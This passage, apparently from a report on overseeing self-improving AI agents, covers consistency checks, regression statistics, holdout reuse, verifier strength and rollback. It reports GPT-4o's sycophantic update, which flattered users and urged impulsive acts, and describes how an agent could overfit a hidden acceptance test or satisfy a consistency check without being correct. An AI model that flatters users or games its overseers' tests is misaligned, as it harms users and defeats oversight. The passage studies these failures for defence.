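These numbers are hard to interpret because a similarity score is a poor measure of correctness. A solution with one wrong number can closely resemble the reference, while a correct solution that uses another method may not. Hermes-4-70B had the highest average similarity score, 0.667, but only 50.7% of its responses were stable, while the very stable Qwen model averaged 0.514. An overseer who chose between these two models by stability would have picked the one whose solutions were less similar to the reference solutions.

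With 19 problems, one changed result moves the stability rate for a form by about 5 percentage points. Each model had only one attempt at each form, with random sampling, so some of the changes probably came from the sampling rather than the wording. Running the unaltered problem many times would show how much a model's answers vary when the wording stays the same.

De Zarzà and colleagues conclude that larger models are less robust than smaller ones, but their figures clearly support this only for Qwen3. The larger gpt-oss model was stable in 64.5% of cases, compared with 27.0% for the smaller one. Which of the two Hermes models is more robust depends on the measure.

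Every model did worse when the problem came with a contrasting scenario or a common misconception, with average drops ranging from 0.09 to 0.45. Adding this material is a stress test that doesn't strictly preserve the problem's meaning, so a changed answer doesn't prove a fault. The study gives some evidence of weaknesses in trained models but none about regressions, because it compared different models rather than successive versions of one.

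### Checking a chess program that no person can beat

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested Leela Chess Zero, which plays chess so much better than any person that human judgment is a very weak oracle for it. The program rates a position from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to 1 (a certain win). No person can say exactly what the right rating is, but a beginner can see that some positions should have the same rating.

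If a player has only one legal move, making it cannot change who should win. Rotating the board also makes no difference in a position with no pawns and no right to castle. Swapping the two players' pieces, with everything else adjusted to match, leaves the game unchanged. The program's rating of the position should stay about the same after the program plays the move it considers best.

| Check | Positions tested | Ratings differ by more than 0.05 | Ratings differ by more than 0.5 |
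|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect the board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Play the recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Swap the players' pieces | 400,000 | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

Large errors were rare, but some were serious. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because White could force checkmate.

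The Breakout player could play well in the mirrored game without mirroring its moves, and the same is true in chess. The relations still work in chess because Fluri and colleagues compared ratings of positions instead of moves. A rating estimates the best result a player can achieve from a position, which is the same for symmetric positions. An overseer could use symmetry in the same way to check an agent that reports how well it expects to do.

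Violations also became rarer as Leela became stronger. When the researchers let it examine eight times as many possibilities per position, the number of violations fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6. The violation count therefore tracked quality in this case, although a program that called every position a draw would have had no violations. A program that searched for positions causing violations found up to nine times as many as random sampling did, so two versions are comparable only if both are tested with the same search or the same positions.

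The same study tested language models on forecasts and legal decisions. GPT-4 predicted sports records that got worse over time, which is impossible. GPT-3.5-turbo was sometimes more likely to grant bail when a suspect had committed more crimes. This violation is much like refusing a loan because the applicant's income is higher.

In a follow-up, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues asked whether consistent forecasters are also accurate. They measured inconsistency by the profit a trader could make from it. For example, if a model gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning the same election, a trader can bet against both and profit whoever wins. Models that were more consistent by this measure tended to have better accuracy scores once the outcomes were known. This is some of the best evidence that a consistency check can help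 rank forecasters before anyone knows the right answers. However, the correlation was found among forecasters meant to be accurate, and it might not hold for an agent that had learned to satisfy the check.

### The update that flattered people

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them toward impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got past the company's checks.

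OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good. In an A/B test, a small number of people used the new version while others kept the old one, and those who tried the new one seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluations and the A/B test and released the new version. By Sunday, April 27, early use had shown that something was wrong, and the company began restoring the old version the next day.

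No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The A/B test compared two versions and gave the wrong result because people often like a model that agrees with them. The training reward also relied partly on this kind of approval. Reading the cases where the two versions differed could have helped, but only if the readers had asked whether the new replies were good for the user, not just pleasant.

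A metamorphic relation could plausibly have caught this. Suppose a tester gives the model a woman's account of a quarrel with her sister, asks who was in the right, and then repeats the test with the sister's account. If the model sides with whoever is writing, its two verdicts contradict each other, which reveals the fault without anyone having to decide who was right. Running many such pairs on both versions would probably have shown a rise in contradictions. But the tester would have had to choose the relation with sycophancy in mind. A rule that similar requests must get similar replies would have missed the problem, because a model that praises every plan satisfies it.

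### Three faults in the servers

A model's answers can get worse even when the model doesn't change. In August and early September 2025, three separate bugs in the systems that run Claude, Anthropic's family of models, degraded its answers. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) summarizes the company's account.

From August 5, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. A routine change on August 29 increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. Meanwhile, a faulty setting on some servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A third bug, in a compiler, sometimes removed the most probable next word from the list of words the model could choose.

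Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations didn't detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Users reported it, but their reports were confusing at first because each bug caused different symptoms on different machines.

An average score is poor at detecting a fault that affects few requests. Suppose that misrouted requests fail 20 percentage points more often than others (an invented figure). If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall success rate falls by only 0.16 points, compared with 3.2 points if 16% are misrouted. A tester who sent the same requests to both groups of servers would see the full 20-point difference.

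Differential testing suits this situation well. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the company as holding its three kinds of hardware to strict standards of equivalence, so each can serve as a pseudo-oracle for the others. The compiler bug also broke a simple property, that the most probable word must be on the list. The program built the list with a fast approximate method, and a tester could have compared its results with those of the exact method.

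Such a test might still have passed, because the bug came and went depending on how many requests the server was handling together, which operations ran before and after, and whether debugging tools were on. The tests would have had to run under the conditions of real use, and Anthropic has since decided to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. Mike Hearn, a software developer quoted by InfoQ, noticed that Anthropic's published test for the compiler bug only printed its results and didn't check them. Chen, Peng and Sun found the same weakness in tests written by agents.

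These bugs could also mislead someone overseeing a self-improving agent. If the incumbent was scored in July and the candidate in late August, the candidate could look worse because of the server bugs. Rerunning both versions at the same time, on the same machines, reduces this risk.

### Three changes to Claude Code

An agent depends on the software around its model as well as the model itself. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, describes three changes to this software that made the company's coding agent worse for some users.

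On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning so that users would wait less. Its evaluations had shown slightly worse results but much shorter delays, and it judged the trade worthwhile. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7. The version comparison had detected the small loss, but Anthropic misjudged how much it mattered to users.

On March 26, Anthropic released a change meant to save money when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. It was supposed to delete the agent's old reasoning once, but a bug made it keep deleting reasoning on every later turn. The agent went on working without remembering why it had made its earlier decisions, and users noticed that it was forgetful and repeated itself.

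The bug had passed several human and automated code reviews, automated unit and end-to-end tests, and a period of use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated experiments then made it hard to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most sessions. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause. It later ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty change again. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 did not.

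A stateful property-based test could plausibly have caught this fault. It would check that, after a long break, the agent still has all the reasoning it has produced since returning. To expose the fault, the generator would have to produce a pause of over an hour followed by at least two turns. As with the second cancellation in the lamp shop, a test that stopped after the first turn would have passed. A metamorphic test could run the same session with and without the pause and compare the later work, but it would need many runs because a coding agent's work varies from run to run anyway.

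On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to keep text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. After complaints, the company removed lines from its instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction on April 20.

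That investigation compared versions, and it found the loss once the tasks included some that the instruction harmed. Checking individual tasks for negative flips might have given an earlier hint, but only on tasks where the loss appeared. Each of the three changes affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked like a vague, general decline. Anthropic says that specific, reproducible examples from users made it possible to find the problems.

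### Do planted faults stand in for real ones?

Much of the evidence for these checks comes from mutants, which are deliberately damaged copies of a system. For example, MDPMorph's relations caught every mutant of its game-playing agents. This result matters to an overseer only if checks that catch mutants also tend to catch real faults.

There is reasonable support for this in ordinary software. Just and colleagues (2014) studied 357 real faults in five Java programs and found that 73% were coupled to common kinds of mutant, meaning that tests which exposed the fault also exposed mutants that earlier tests had missed. The other 27% were not coupled to these kinds of mutant.

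There is much less evidence for machine-learning systems. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that researchers often use mutants because real faults are scarce and hard to reproduce. It found no earlier systematic study of how well these mutants represent real faults. The usual justification for using mutants assumes that competent programmers write nearly correct programs, so real faults are small slips, and that tests able to catch simple faults will also catch complicated ones.

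The first assumption fits a bug in training code better than a fault in a trained network, because no programmer wrote the network's internal numbers. Training also involves chance, so running the same program twice can produce two different networks, and a test may catch a mutant in one run and miss it in the next.

The regressions at OpenAI and Anthropic were much subtler than the mutants in MDPMorph, many of which could not complete a single task. A check could catch every badly damaged network and still miss these regressions. The flattering version of GPT-4o did well on most evaluations. The routing error at first affected fewer than 1% of requests, the memory bug appeared only after an hour's pause, and the word limit caused a 3% drop on one evaluation.

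Testers can plant faults that are more like real ones. For example, they could send 1% of an agent's requests to a weaker model, delete its notes after a long break, or reward it slightly for agreeing with the user, and then see which checks detect the faults. These planted faults would still resemble only the kinds that someone has already found.

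## How much evidence should an overseer demand before accepting a change?

The word limit that Anthropic added to Claude Code lowered its score on one evaluation by 3%. A drop that small is hard to tell from chance, because an agent's score varies between tests even when the agent doesn't change. If a version succeeds in 80% of runs and an overseer tests it twice, with 100 runs each time, the two scores will differ by at least 5 points about four times in ten.

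### How many runs does it take to see a drop?

If the incumbent succeeds with probability p and the candidate with probability q, each version needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

runs. The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, which means that if the two versions are equally good, the test will still report a difference 5% of the time. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which means that if the versions really do differ by p − q, the test will detect the difference 80% of the time and miss it the other 20%. The table applies the formula to an incumbent that succeeds in 80% of runs.

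| Candidate's true success rate | Runs needed per version |
|---|---|
| 60% | 80 |
| 70% | 290 |
| 75% | 1,090 |
| 78% | 6,500 |
| 79% | 25,600 |

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) puts the cost of one complex run with a leading model at $5 to $15, so 1,090 runs of each version would cost about $11,000 to $33,000. Reusing the incumbent's old runs halves the bill, but then a server fault during the new runs can look like a fault in the candidate.

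Giving both versions the same tasks also helps, because only the tasks on which their results differ affect the comparison. If their results differ on 12% of tasks, telling an 80% success rate from a 75% one takes about 370 tasks instead of 1,090.

Repeating the same few tasks reduces uncertainty much less than running the same number of independent tasks. In *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, Wang and Qi (2026) ran an airline customer-service agent four times on each of 20 tasks. The four runs of a task usually had the same result, so the uncertainty in a version's score was about ±24 percentage points, whereas 80 independent runs would have given about ±11.

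A gate also needs a rule for unclear results. If it rejects a candidate only when the test shows a statistically significant drop, then with 100 runs per version it would catch a drop from 80% to 75% only 13% of the time, and most slightly worse candidates would get in. A more cautious gate accepts a candidate only when the test rules out any loss larger than the overseer tolerates, but with too few runs it will reject good candidates.

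Bhardwaj adds a third verdict, "inconclusive". Suppose an agent must succeed at least 85% of the time. If it succeeds in 45 of 50 runs, its true rate could plausibly be from 79% to 96%, so the result is inconclusive. If it succeeds in 180 of 200, the range narrows to 85% to 93%, and the agent passes.

An overseer can often save runs by checking the evidence after each one and stopping when it clearly favors one side, a method known as Wald's sequential test. Telling a 90% success rate from 80%, with 5% false alarms and 10% misses, takes about 100 runs in a fixed-length test and about 55 on average in a sequential one. The overseer must choose the stopping rule in advance, because stopping whenever the results look bad would produce many more false alarms.

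### Behavioral fingerprints

A pass-or-fail result leaves out most of what happened in a run, so Bhardwaj records each run as a behavioral fingerprint. This is a list of 14 numbers describing, for example, how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took, how long its answer was, whether it recovered from errors and what the run cost. A statistical test then compares the average fingerprints of two versions, allowing for how the numbers normally vary together. If a candidate searches three times where the incumbent searched once, the test may detect the difference in a few runs, even if the pass rate has hardly changed.

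Bhardwaj tried this with four models on tasks in online shopping, customer support and programming.

| Method | Average runs per comparison | Comparisons in which it detected a change |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, fixed number of runs | 100 | 0% |
| Pass rate, sequential test | 22 | 0% |
| Sequential test with fingerprints | 20.3 | 86% |

The 86% in the last column (79% elsewhere in the paper) is the share of comparisons in which the fingerprints showed some change in behavior. The first two methods had no drop to find, because Bhardwaj planted no regressions and the pass rate stayed at 100% throughout. A gate that rejected every flagged version would have had no evidence that any of them had become worse.

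Most of the saving in runs came from the sequential test, which stopped after 22 runs each time because no run failed. An agent that sometimes fails would usually need more runs. Bhardwaj also reports a version that analyzes stored records instead of new runs, but acknowledges that stored records alone cannot show whether a new candidate has regressed.

Fingerprints can detect that an agent has changed but not whether it has become worse, and they can miss changes that make it worse. A loan agent that starts approving the wrong people might use the same tools, take the same number of steps and write letters of the same length as before. An overseer can use fingerprints to decide which candidates to test further, but needs other evidence to accept or reject them.

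### Small losses that add up

Because small drops are hard to detect, a gate may allow some loss in each round, as the sealed audit does. If it allows a 5% relative loss each time, ten such losses leave 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of the starting score. An agent that began with an 80% success rate would then fall to about 48% even though every candidate passed the gate.

The remedy is to compare each candidate with a fixed version as well, such as the last one a person approved. Detecting a single 5% loss, from 80% to 76%, takes about 1,680 runs per version, but detecting the whole fall from 80% to 48% takes only about 30. If the overseer also limits the total loss from the fixed version to 10%, a steady decline of 5% a round will exceed that limit in the third round.

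A fixed version becomes a weak standard once the agent has improved, so the overseer may want to use the best earlier version as well. But that version's recorded score is partly luck.

Suppose 20 versions all have a true success rate of 80%, and each gets 100 test runs. The best of them will score about 87% on average. If the next candidate must score within 5% of that, it needs at least 83 successes, and a candidate exactly as good as the others will fall short nearly three quarters of the time. The overseer can avoid this by rerunning the best earlier version alongside the candidate on new tests, instead of relying on its old score.

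### Why a hidden test wears out

A hidden test gives a fair estimate of a candidate's quality only if the candidate doesn't depend on the test. The first candidate tested meets this condition, but Dwork, Feldman and colleagues explain in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) that results can reveal something about the test's particular examples. If the next candidate builds on those results, it may fit those examples better than new ones.

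*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows that entrants in machine-learning competitions, who submit answers and see their scores on a public leaderboard, can use those scores to climb the leaderboard without getting better at the task. Suppose the hidden test has 4,000 yes-or-no questions. An entrant submits 1,000 sets of random guesses, keeps the sets that scored at least 50%, and combines them by majority vote. By a rough calculation, the combined answers will be right on about 61% of those questions but only 50% of new ones. A self-improving agent that keeps whatever changes a hidden test accepts can inflate its score in the same way without anyone intending it.

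The method of Dwork and colleagues gives a limit on the damage when the agent learns only whether the gate accepted each candidate:

1. After k answers, the agent can have received at most 2ᵏ different sequences of "accept" and "reject". If nothing else about the hidden test reaches the agent, it can have arrived at no more than 2ᵏ different versions.
2. Consider one of those versions before anyone has drawn the test. If the test has n independent cases, each scored from 0 to 1, the chance that the version's test average differs from its true average by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). This is Hoeffding's inequality.
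3. The chance that this happens to at least one of the 2ᵏ versions is therefore at most 2ᵏ × 2e^(−2nε²).
4. Let η be the chance of error that the overseer allows. Setting the expression in step 3 equal to η and solving for ε gives

ε = √[(k ln 2 + ln(2/η)) / (2n)].

With η = 0.05, the overseer can be 95% sure that the final version's test average is within the following distance of its true average.

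| Answers given | 100 independent tests | 1,000 independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.19 |

A test with 100 cases guarantees very little after 20 answers. Revealing scores makes the bound much worse. If each of the 20 answers were an average reported to three decimal places, with 1,001 possible values, the bound for 1,000 cases would rise from 0.09 to 0.27.

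The limit is lower when the overseer rarely accepts changes. If the overseer decides in advance to replace the test after the second acceptance, 20 rounds allow only 211 different sequences of answers instead of about a million, and the limit at 1,000 tests falls to 0.07.

Blum and Hardt use a similar idea in the Ladder, a leaderboard that shows a new score only if it beats the entrant's best so far by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. The largest possible error then grows only with the logarithm of the number of entries, while the guessing attack on an ordinary leaderboard produces an error that grows with the square root. However, *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the test needs to grow in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant holds. Several agents sharing their results would raise the same problem.

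An acceptance gate could also require a clear improvement from every change, which would prevent slow decline too. But it would reject small improvements and harmless simplifications, such as those Weng's agents made after each new best score.

These bounds describe the worst case. In a competition on the website Kaggle, with 1,785 scored entries from 200 teams, Blum and Hardt found little sign that entrants had fitted their answers to the hidden test. They suggest that people who check only whether they have clearly beaten their previous best are in effect already using the Ladder. Still, an overseer who can easily create new tests, for example by changing a game's random seeds, has little reason to reuse old ones.

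### Measuring the verifier

More runs don't help if the gate misjudges them. Wang and Qi study verifiers, which are programs or language models that decide whether an agent's work is acceptable. They define a verifier's strength as the correlation between its verdicts and those of a trusted reference on the same runs. Perfect agreement scores 1, and always giving the same verdict scores 0. Accuracy can hide that failure, because a verifier that approves everything is still 90% accurate when 90% of the runs are good.

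A language model on the researchers' own platform had this fault. It was meant to score sets of training examples for diversity, from 0 to 1, and give lower scores to sets in which a few tasks supplied most of the examples. In the configuration the platform used, it returned 0.250 in all 40 test runs, however unbalanced the set was.

Wang and Qi tested 37 configurations and found that in nine, the score did not respond to imbalance at all and no error message appeared. All nine used the smallest of three judge models, but so did 33 of the 37 configurations, so that alone doesn't show that the model was the cause. There is better evidence from a test that gave all three models identical inputs, in which the two larger models responded to the imbalance and the smallest did not.

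An overseer can easily find this fault by removing the property that the judge is supposed to assess, running the judge again and checking whether the score changes. A precise instruction also helped. When told to give at most 0.10 if one task supplied more than half of the examples, the judge did so in all 30 runs, compared with none of 30 under the original wording.

On the 80 airline runs, a language-model judge had a strength of 0.70. Another verifier, which compared the agent's actions with a reference list, had almost the same strength, 0.67. The judge wrongly accepted 10% of the failed runs and wrongly rejected 21% of the successful ones, while the action check wrongly accepted 21% and wrongly rejected 12%. The sample was too small to establish that the two verifiers tend to make opposite mistakes, but the example shows why an overseer should measure wrong acceptances separately, since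 those errors let a worse candidate in.

Even the 0.70 is uncertain, with a plausible range of 0.36 to 1.00, because all four wrong acceptances came from one task. To be confident that a verifier wrongly accepts at most 5% of failures, an overseer would need to see it reject every failed attempt across about 59 different tasks.

The reference was also imperfect because it relied almost entirely on comparing the final database with a target. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports 24 airline tasks in the same benchmark on which an agent can pass that comparison by doing nothing.

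Wang and Qi couldn't confirm that a weaker verifier chooses worse changes. They randomly reversed a growing share of the reference's verdicts and used the results to choose among eight candidates. When the verdicts had become useless, the chosen candidate's success rate was 6.7 percentage points lower than with the intact reference, but the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). A second set of tasks, in retail, showed no trend. The candidates were so similar that even a random choice lowered the success rate only slightly, and the researchers estimate that they would have needed about 220 test tasks instead of 20. An overseer therefore can't use this experiment to decide how strong a verifier needs to be.

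### Undoing a bad change

Some bad changes will get past any gate, so it matters whether the overseer can reverse them. Wang and Qi call this recoverability. They found that restoring a saved copy of the agent's old prompt brought back its old behavior, as one would expect. The restored agent matched the original's results on 95% of the test tasks, the same rate they got by rerunning the original.

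They then hid the old prompt and had a model write a new one to undo the change. Three attempts matched the original's results on 75%, 83% and 90% of tasks, compared with 98% for the unchanged agent on the same tasks. The gate rejected all three. The attempts were very similar, so this tested only one kind of rewritten prompt.

Keeping the old version is therefore worthwhile, because it takes little effort and lets the overseer undo a bad change. If the agent stores lessons between runs, the saved copy should include its memory. Developers who fine-tune a model's weights without saving the earlier ones cannot go back to the previous model.

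Restoring an agent's old prompt doesn't undo what the agent did in the meantime, such as making bookings or issuing refunds. In tests that simulated such tasks, three accepted changes each altered the results of 24% to 28% of tasks, compared with 8% between two tests of the unchanged agent. The average difference was about 17 percentage points. In total, 20 results went from pass to fail and 18 from fail to pass, so the average score hardly moved.

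An overseer can limit this harm by first using the candidate for a small share of the work. If a change alters 17% of a bank's loan decisions, using it for 50 of the next 1,000 applications would affect about 9 decisions instead of 170.

### Verifiers written by a model

Many tasks come with no verifier, and an obvious shortcut is to have a model write one. The Veritas system helps a coding agent do this. It gives the agent a list of the evidence the verifier will receive, rules for some subjects, such as finance and airline bookings, and nine general principles. One principle is that a verifier should check results, not details the task leaves open. The agent does not see a reference solution or any attempt at the task.

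With the model GLM-5.2, verifiers written this way agreed with the official verdicts more closely than verifiers from seven other coding tools did. This held on all four benchmarks that Zhang, Bai and colleagues scored by running the work. The lead over the best rival was 0.03 to 0.08, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Repeating a test of the same tool changed its score by 0.04 in one case and 0.08 in another, so the ranking on any one benchmark could be partly luck.

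On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the Veritas verifiers rejected 97% of empty attempts and 89% of the incomplete or damaged solutions that the official tests also rejected. But they accepted only 45% of the correct reference solutions. The other tools' verifiers accepted 30% to 42%, partly because some tools often failed to produce a working verifier. *Built on Broken Assumptions* found the same tendency to reject correct solutions in this model's test suites.

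Official verifiers more often made the opposite mistake, accepting incorrect solutions. Zhang, Bai and colleagues shortened or damaged the reference solutions to produce 133 altered versions, and 44 of them passed the official Terminal-Bench tests. Of those 44, 34 still met every requirement, while the other 10 broke a requirement that the tests didn't check.

The comparison is somewhat biased because the researchers excluded 22 of the 66 tasks after the official tests rejected the reference solution. They attributed these failures to their own setup, but the exclusion would also have removed any official test that really was too strict.

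A verifier that is too strict can push an agent in the wrong direction, even though rejecting a change leaves the incumbent in place. One Terminal-Bench task was to predict which positions in a protein sequence carry an unnamed feature. A verifier from another tool used a rule guessed from the training examples and required an exact match with its predictions. The rule was wrong, so the verifier rejected the correct solution. An agent that kept revising its work until this verifier accepted it would have had to reproduce the mistake.

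Zhang, Bai and colleagues also used an acceptance gate to improve Veritas itself, and later made it stricter. In the first 11 rounds, an edit passed if average agreement rose and no benchmark result got worse, and two edits did. In the last seven rounds, an edit had to show a significant gain, improve agreement again in a confirmation run, and show a significant gain across both runs combined. None passed, either because the edits were useless or perhaps because the tests were too small to show their value.

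### When a person should decide

Wang and Qi's platform can accept a candidate, reject it, or record that the evidence is insufficient and refer the case to a person. Bhardwaj also sends inconclusive results to manual review. The current version can stay in use until the reviewer decides.

An overseer has good reason to involve a person when:

- The tests cannot rule out an unacceptable loss, and more runs would cost more than a person's time.
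- Nobody has measured the verifier's strength since its model, instructions or settings last changed.
- There is no stored copy of the old version, or the agent takes actions that nobody can reverse.
- Two checks disagree, for example when the score rises but the candidate starts violating a metamorphic relation.
- The candidate fails a test that may be obsolete.

A candidate that breaks a firm safety rule doesn't need this review, because the gate can reject it outright. A small, reversible change doesn't need it either if a well-measured verifier has clearly shown it to be an improvement.

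Review can be manageable even when a test is large, because a person can judge only the tasks where the two versions disagree, about 44 of the 370 above. The reviewer should not know which version gave which answer, since people may favor the version they expect to be better. Reading a few of the answers the versions share may also reveal mistakes that both make.

Human review also reveals information about hidden tests. A reviewer who reads the failures and then advises the agent's developers reveals much more than a single "reject" would, so the overseer should treat those tests as no longer hidden.

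The reviewer may be no better than the loan agent at predicting who will repay. But the bank's managers can still decide how many loans to risk on a new version before the first repayment records come in.
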